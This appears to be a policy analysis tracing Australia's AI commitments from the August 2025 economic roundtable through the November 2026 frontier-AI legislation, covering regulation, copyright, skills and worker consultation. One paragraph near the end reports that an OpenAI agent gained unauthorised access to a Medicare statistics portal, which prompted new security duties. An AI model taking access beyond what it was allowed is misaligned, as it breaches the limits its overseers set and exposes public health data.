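Chalmers announced the results on the afternoon of 21 August. He divided them into ten directions for reform, about ten actions that ministers could take quickly, and a longer list of further work. AI appeared in all three, according to the Australian Treasury transcript.

| List | What Chalmers announced on AI | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Reform directions | Make AI a national priority | The government as a whole |
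| Quick actions | Release an APS AI Plan, for the Australian Public Service | Gallagher |
| Quick actions | Finish the National AI Capability Plan sooner, with national interest principles for data centres | Ayres |
| Further work | Carry out a gap analysis to decide between one AI Act and existing law | No minister named |
| Further work | Continue the existing process on copyright | Rowland |
| Further work | Build on broad agreement about recommendations 5 to 10 of a Jobs and Skills Australia study | The education and skills ministers |
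| Further work | Use AI to improve government services, keeping a human element in decisions | Gallagher |

Making AI a national priority was the sixth of the ten directions, alongside aims such as building more homes and improving the tax system. This direction alone committed the government to very little. The two quick actions were more concrete, but Chalmers presented both as work that ministers had already begun and would now speed up. He gave no release date for either plan.

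The gap analysis was the most important item for regulation. Two weeks earlier, Chalmers had declined to commit to one. He now said the government would examine whether existing legislation could meet its objectives or whether it needed "one overarching bill". He did not set a deadline. He also did not mention the mandatory guardrails, so businesses still did not know whether the government had abandoned them.

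Chalmers was more careful about copyright than McManus or MEAA. He said people had moved "a little bit closer together" but had no unanimous view. He announced no payment scheme and left the matter with Rowland, who ruled out a text and data mining exception two months later.

No reporter at the press conference asked Chalmers about AI. Most questions were about tax and a proposed road user charge, on which he had reported more agreement than usual.

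### The Jobs and Skills Australia study

The skills recommendations came from Jobs and Skills Australia's *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025), published five days before the roundtable. The agency broke each occupation into tasks and gave every task two scores between 0 and 1, one for automation (how far generative AI could do the task by itself) and one for augmentation (how far it could help a person do the task). It then averaged the scores across the tasks in each occupation.

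About 4% of the workforce were in occupations with a high automation score (0.7 or more). Another 17% were in the medium range (0.5 to 0.7), and 79% were below it. Augmentation scores were much higher, with 87% of workers in occupations that scored medium or high. Clerical and administrative jobs were the most exposed to automation. In a later summary of the study, the Australian Government (2026) said generative AI could augment around 55% of tasks and automate 13% on average.

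A score shows whether the technology could be applied to a task, but the researchers warned that it did not show how well AI would do it. It also does not show how many employers will adopt AI, or whether they will use the time saved to produce more or to employ fewer people. The researchers based their scores on the AI of the time and expected them to change. They thought AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps with little supervision, were much more likely to automate structured, predictable work. The 4% is therefore a poor guide to how many jobs AI will eventually threaten. The researchers found no evidence yet of widespread job displacement in Australia, but noted that this might be because adoption was at an early stage.

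The researchers also found that many employees were using generative AI without their employer's oversight, which they called "shadow use". Kennedy had described the same thing in the public service. The ACTU's proposal would require employers to reach an agreement before introducing AI, but such an agreement would not obviously cover tools that staff have already introduced themselves.

Recommendations 5 to 10 are about skills and data. Governments would make digital and AI skills a priority throughout the education and training system (5), add AI literacy to basic skills programs (6), and put current digital and AI skills into university and vocational qualifications (7). They would also consider how to promote short courses, including for people moving into growing occupations (8), keep teachers' and trainers' skills up to date (9), and collect and report regular data on the transition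 (10).

The four recommendations Chalmers left out are about who would manage the change. Jobs and Skills Australia wanted the federal government to lead the transition (1), with a National Compact setting out the roles and commitments of those involved in the labour market (2) and a central, independent institution to coordinate it (3). It also wanted governments to set an example in their own use of AI (4). The APS AI Plan might partly achieve this last recommendation.

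Business groups and unions could easily agree on the later recommendations because all six are addressed to governments. None would require an employer to train anyone, pay a levy or consult staff, and under three of them governments would only have to consider options. The compact and the new institution could have given unions a continuing role in decisions about AI, which was much closer to the subject of their dispute with business.

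### What each side got

Chalmers did not include AI Implementation Agreements in his announcement, nor the regulator and funding penalties that the ACTU wanted to back them up. He said his lists were not comprehensive, so he had not formally rejected the idea. But he had been reluctant to give workers an effective veto, and nothing at the roundtable gave him reason to change his mind. The unions kept the possibility of an AI Act, got support for more training, and talked with the Tech Council about paying creators.

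The Business Council did better than others, as Chalmers agreed to its request that ministers review existing laws for gaps before writing new ones. He also announced a wider effort to cut red tape. But he did not promise that the review would end without an AI Act, nor did he decide to abandon the guardrails.

The result was mixed for the Tech Council. Chalmers offered no copyright exception, Farquhar's most urgent request. The data centre principles could help attract investment if they made approvals more predictable, or raise costs if they imposed strict conditions on energy and water. Farquhar and Chalmers both wanted government agencies to use AI more.

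Chalmers was due to meet OpenAI on 18 September, and Treasury's *Meeting Brief* (2025) suggested which AI announcements from the roundtable he might share. It listed the APS AI Plan first, then the faster national plan, including the data centre principles. It did not list the gap analysis or copyright. In the background notes, officials added that unions and business broadly agreed that improving the skills system was important.

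The selection partly reflects the audience, since a brief for a meeting with a company will naturally start with what interests that company. OpenAI had told Treasury officials in June that computing power and data centres were important and that Australia needed to improve planning and approvals. The brief also explains why the government wanted principles. Data centres used 2% of the electricity from Australia's main grid in 2024–25, and under one scenario that would reach about 7% by 2029–30. Under the heading of sensitivities, officials noted that investors and business wanted "regulatory clarity on AI". Four weeks after the roundtable, Chalmers could tell OpenAI about two plans in progress, but he could not say whether Australia would have an AI Act.

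## What became of the commitments?

The government released both of the promised AI plans by early December 2025, less than four months after the roundtable. In the National AI Plan, it dropped the mandatory guardrails and decided against a single AI Act. In July 2026, Albanese changed course and promised AI legislation, and in November 2026 he added a regulator. The ACTU's proposal for AI Implementation Agreements made almost no progress.

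### The APS AI Plan

Gallagher's plan for the public service came out in November 2025. The Australian Government summarised it the following March in a response to a parliamentary inquiry into digital technology at work. Basic AI training became compulsory for all staff in the agencies that follow the government's AI policy. Each agency would appoint a chief AI officer, and a new AI Review Committee would strengthen oversight across the service. Kennedy had told the roundtable that the government could not stop public servants from using personal AI accounts, so it made sense to train them and give them approved tools.

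Two parts of the plan related to the dispute between unions and employers. The Australian Public Service Commission, which sets employment policy for the service, was working with agencies and unions on guidance about consulting staff over AI. The guidance was still unfinished in March 2026. The government also tightened its contracts so that suppliers stay accountable for their services whether or not they use AI. The ACTU had wanted the government to go much further and refuse contracts to any employer without an AI Implementation Agreement.

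In August, Chalmers described the APS AI Plan as work that ministers had already begun, so the roundtable probably affected when the plan came out more than whether it did.

### The National AI Plan

Ayres launched the National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Its three goals were to capture the economic opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. Some of the accompanying spending was older. In its March response, the government listed a $47 million graduate program, a $17 million network of centres helping small firms to adopt AI, and $1 billion for critical technologies, all dating from 2023 or 2024.

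The government's main decision was not to introduce a standalone AI Act or mandatory guardrails, as the law firm MinterEllison explained in *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. Existing laws, including those on privacy and consumer protection, would continue to apply. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reported the government's statement that feedback on the guardrails proposal had helped to shape the plan, and also pointed to the Productivity Commission's advice. The government went further than the pause the Commission had recommended.

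The government also founded an AI Safety Institute, which Ayres (2025) had announced the week before the plan came out. In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), the government asked the institute to test AI systems, monitor risks and advise regulators, who remained responsible for enforcing the law. This was close to what the Business Council had asked for in June 2025.

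Mitchell, of the ACTU, praised the plan even though it included neither the Act nor the agreements he had asked for. Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government's AI plan 'abandons' safety guardrails* reported that he said the plan had workers' rights at its heart. Researchers at the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, were less impressed, noting that the government was offering workers training and new skills instead of protecting their existing conditions.

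### The gap analysis

The government settled the question of a single Act in December 2025, but no economy-wide gap analysis appears to have been published by late 2026.

The plan's safety chapter instead refers to separate reviews of particular areas. Treasury had reviewed consumer law and found that it protected buyers of AI products as strongly as buyers of other goods and services, with only minor points to clarify. The Therapeutic Goods Administration had reviewed the rules on medical software, and a review of AI in healthcare dated from 2024. From then on, regulators would report any gaps they found to the AI Safety Institute. This replaced a review that had an end point with an ongoing process, and the chapter sets no date for publishing the results.

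Niloufer Selvadurai, of Macquarie Law School, welcomed the approach as "premised on a regulatory gap-analysis", according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, which hosted the launch, called the reliance on older laws a "structural gamble" and argued that Ayres had not explained how the government would handle risks that cut across privacy, competition and employment law. This is a serious weakness in a field-by-field approach, because each regulator might reasonably regard such a risk as another regulator's responsibility.

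Workplace law was the most obvious omission. Black, of the Business Council, responded to the plan by calling for a comprehensive gap analysis of workplace protections before anyone proposed to expand them. In April 2026 Rishworth said her department was still working on one, and it was "a live question" whether the current settings were fit for purpose. The government had therefore rejected a single Act before it finished reviewing the area of law that unions and employers had argued about most.

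Treasury officials checked the roundtable's results in February 2026. The released pages of Treasury's *Progress of Economic Reform Roundtable* (2026) cover the APS AI Plan and the National AI Plan but not the gap analysis. This is weak evidence of neglect, because officials were tracking the ten quick actions, Chalmers had listed the gap analysis as further work, and Treasury left out pages it had redacted in full. But because the analysis was on the slower list, officials could report significant progress without it.

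### Data centre principles

The same progress report has an entry for the National AI Plan "including national interest principles for data centres". Under that heading, officials described the plan but did not mention the principles.

By April 2026 the government had expectations for data centre developers covering energy, water and the training of construction workers. Rishworth outlined them in a speech to a Financial Review conference. The government would prioritise proposals that invested in skills, and planned to work with the states to build the expectations into their approval processes. She suggested that developers could set minimum amounts of work for apprentices and pay experienced tradespeople to qualify as trainers. At that stage, a company that ignored the expectations was more likely to face a slower approval than a legal penalty.

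Albanese proposed much tougher conditions in July. Data centres would have to pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, underwrite new power supply and put at least as much electricity into the grid as they used, according to the law firm Gadens in *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation*. They would also have to limit their water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure. Farquhar, by contrast, had envisaged Australia attracting data centres by removing obstacles.

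Investors had not obviously lost interest. On 1 September 2026 Chalmers estimated the pipeline of data centre investment at $150 billion by 2030. Companies may still cancel some of those projects, and many made their plans before July. But the estimate counts against Farquhar's argument that copyright law was holding back data centres, because almost a year earlier the government had ruled out the exception he wanted.

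### Skills and jobs data

Chalmers had also promised to build on six skills recommendations from Jobs and Skills Australia. By March 2026 the Future Skills Organisation, a government-funded, industry-led body, was developing AI skills for nationally accredited courses. The federal and Victorian governments had set up a TAFE Centre of Excellence for AI (TAFE is the public system of vocational colleges). Rishworth told the April conference that she wanted AI literacy in basic skills programs, which suggests this recommendation had not yet been fully carried out.

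Most of the rest is hard to credit to the roundtable. The government launched a million free places on a short online AI course in October 2025, but it did so through the existing National AI Centre. A pilot of short university courses had been running since 2023.

The recommendation on regular data may prove the most useful. Rishworth's department was preparing a report on how the labour market had changed since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. She said young graduates were still finding work and the mix of jobs was not changing faster than usual. Growth had slowed slightly in the most exposed occupations, such as filing clerks and keyboard operators. She warned that the data described one point in time and was not a forecast.

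### Worker consultation

Rishworth's main offer to unions was the AI Employment and Workplaces Forum, where they can talk with government and employers. She chaired its first ministerial meeting on 29 April 2026. AAP's *Canaries in AI coalmine still chirping, jobs data shows* reported that the forum's members included the ACTU's secretary and the chief executives of employer groups. Its five themes were trust, capability, transparency, safety and productivity.

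She described the Forum as "newly elevated", and it seems to have grown out of an existing working group on AI and workplace relations. Its entry in the Australian Government Directory, *AI Employment and Workplaces Forum*, promises "tangible actions and outcomes", but the Forum's job is to discuss and advise. The day before it met, Rishworth said that "tripartism does not, and should not, involve a right of veto", repeating the objection that Chalmers had made to the ACTU's proposal before the roundtable.

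She was more sympathetic to the reasons behind the proposal. She told employers to involve staff in adopting AI, find them other roles where possible and share the productivity gains through higher pay. The government's March response supplied some of the evidence that Mitchell had left out in 2025. Case studies from across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had often identified worker consultation as an important factor in the success of AI projects. This evidence supports good consultation, but it doesn't show whether compulsory agreement would bring the same benefits.

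Employers did not dispute that consultation was good practice. The Business Council of Australia's guide, *Adopting AI in the workplace*, recommended a workforce that is "skilled, consulted and shares in the gains". The disagreement was about whether a worker could do anything when an employer ignored this advice.

The ACTU also agreed on a non-binding framework with Microsoft in January 2026. Even a binding deal with one technology company would have delivered only a small part of what the ACTU wanted.

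Consultation with workers about AI remained patchy. *Worker union criticises 'uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric' AI rollout* (McNamara, 2026) covers an Australian Services Union survey in which 33.2% of members reported consultation specifically about AI and 32.5% reported training. The share expecting AI to change their role significantly within three years had risen from 39.9% to 51.3% in a year. Union members who answer a survey about AI may be more worried than other workers, but the low consultation figure is consistent with the complaints unions took to the roundtable.

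A review of work health and safety law may offer unions a more promising route. The ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026) reports that the reviewers recommended stronger consultation rights and a national strategy on AI risks such as surveillance, heavier workloads and loss of control over work. Employers already have to consult workers about health and safety risks, including those from AI. Ministers could strengthen that duty without creating a new kind of agreement, but they had not adopted the recommendations when the review came out in October.

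### Copyright

Rowland ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025, and the government repeated the decision in the National AI Plan. Between October and December, her department consulted its existing Copyright and AI Reference Group, a panel of interested organisations, on which other parts of copyright law needed attention.

The talks between the ACTU and the Tech Council do not seem to have produced a payment model. When the government described its copyright work in March 2026, it mentioned the reference group but no proposal from the two organisations. In July, the Attorney-General was still consulting on how to protect creators.

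Albanese then promised that artists, writers, musicians and journalists would keep control over the use and price of their work, and that no company could train AI on Australian creative works without the creator's consent. This went further than anything in the August 2025 announcements. Gadens thought the protections could become among the strongest in the world. The ADM+S Centre said nobody yet knew how, or how well, the government would carry out the promise.

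The promise would matter much more for AI models trained overseas, where Australian copyright law does not apply, than for those trained in Australia, where developers generally need permission already. The government might, for example, require consent or payment before a model can be sold in Australia, but this would be difficult to enforce without knowing what data the developer had used for training. Most of the promise's value to creators depends on how the government deals with overseas training.

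### The Australian Standards for AI

Albanese announced the Australian Standards for AI in a speech at the University of Sydney in mid-July 2026. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that a new Office of AI in his own department would draft them, and that he expected to introduce legislation in early 2027. *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, from the law firm Baker McKenzie, said the office would also coordinate AI work across government. Until then, Ayres's department had led on AI policy.

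He cited global instability and warned against leaving Australia's security "to the control of foreign monopolies", reasons that had little to do with the roundtable's debate on productivity. Public concern about data centres was also growing. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, Ayres presented the standards as a way to ensure that investment happened "on Australia's terms".

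Ministers followed the speech on 20 July with a list of AI safety priorities. The list, from the Attorney-General's Department and others, included a digital duty of care for AI companies, a second round of privacy reform and possible changes to consumer law. Ministers promised to pursue AI safety at work through Rishworth's Forum. Fraser welcomed the renewed energy but argued that most of the priorities were old initiatives that the government had put off for months or even years.

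Chalmers gave his own assessment on 19 August, a year after the roundtable began. In the Australian Treasury's *12 months of economic reform* (2026), he claimed to have delivered more economic reform in that year than was delivered in the previous 25 years. On AI, he listed the National AI Plan, the AI Safety Institute and "releasing Australian Standards for AI". He estimated the benefit of several other items, including $10.2 billion a year from cutting red tape, but gave no estimate for AI.

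The claim about the standards was premature. Albanese had announced what they should achieve, but the Office of AI still had to draft them. Two weeks later, Chalmers wrote in *Australia can be big winner from AI revolution* (The Australian Financial Review, 2026) that the standards "will be world-leading". The AI Safety Institute had not been one of his roundtable commitments. Of the three items, only the National AI Plan came directly from the lists he had read out in August 2025, and officials were already working on it before the meeting.

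### The November 2026 announcement

On 10 November Albanese said the legislation would include binding duties for companies developing frontier AI, the most capable models. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security during development and use, and quickly report incidents to the government. A new regulator could impose significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety frameworks.

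A security breach prompted the November measures. In June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government ordered a rapid review in September, after OpenAI reported the breach, and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Some recommended only that the government consider a measure, such as compulsory reporting when AI systems misbehave, so accepting all 18 did not commit it to adopting every measure. The breach explains why the November measures focused so heavily on security, but it does not explain the July announcement, which came before the review.

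The November duties were only for frontier developers, whereas the 2024 guardrails would also have bound organisations that use high-risk AI, including employers. Under the November measures, a supermarket chain introducing an AI rostering tool would have no new obligations to its staff.

In the ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*, Mitchell nevertheless congratulated Albanese on "decisive action" and said that the Medicare breach proved AI companies could not regulate themselves. He had reason to be pleased, because unions had been calling for legislation and a regulator since 2024. The measures matched the ACTU's July 2025 proposal much more closely on institutions than on rights at work.

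| What the ACTU asked for in July 2025 | Position after the November 2026 announcement |
|---|---|
| An agreement with staff before an employer introduces AI | No new duty on employers; talks through a Forum without a veto |
| Guarantees on job security | None |
| Guarantees on training and retraining | Public funding for courses, with no new duty on employers |
| Openness about how the employer uses AI | A theme for the Forum; the new disclosure duties are for developers |
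| Protection of workers' privacy and data | Consultation on wider privacy reform |
| A national AI Act | Legislation on AI standards, due in early 2027 |
| A National AI Authority to support the agreements | A regulator for frontier AI companies |
| Loss of public funding for employers without an agreement | Penalties for AI companies that break the new safety rules |

The ACTU knew the announcement left this gap. In the same statement, it said workers' rights also had to address the "harmful deployment" of AI by large companies, and pointed out that Qantas had announced 850 job cuts that day while speeding up its use of AI. Melissa Donnelly, by then the ACTU's secretary, had told a parliamentary committee the week before that there was little meaningful consultation, and had asked for a regulator with power over AI in workplaces (Sugue, 2026, *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate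 inquiry*). Parliament could still add that power when it considers the legislation in 2027.
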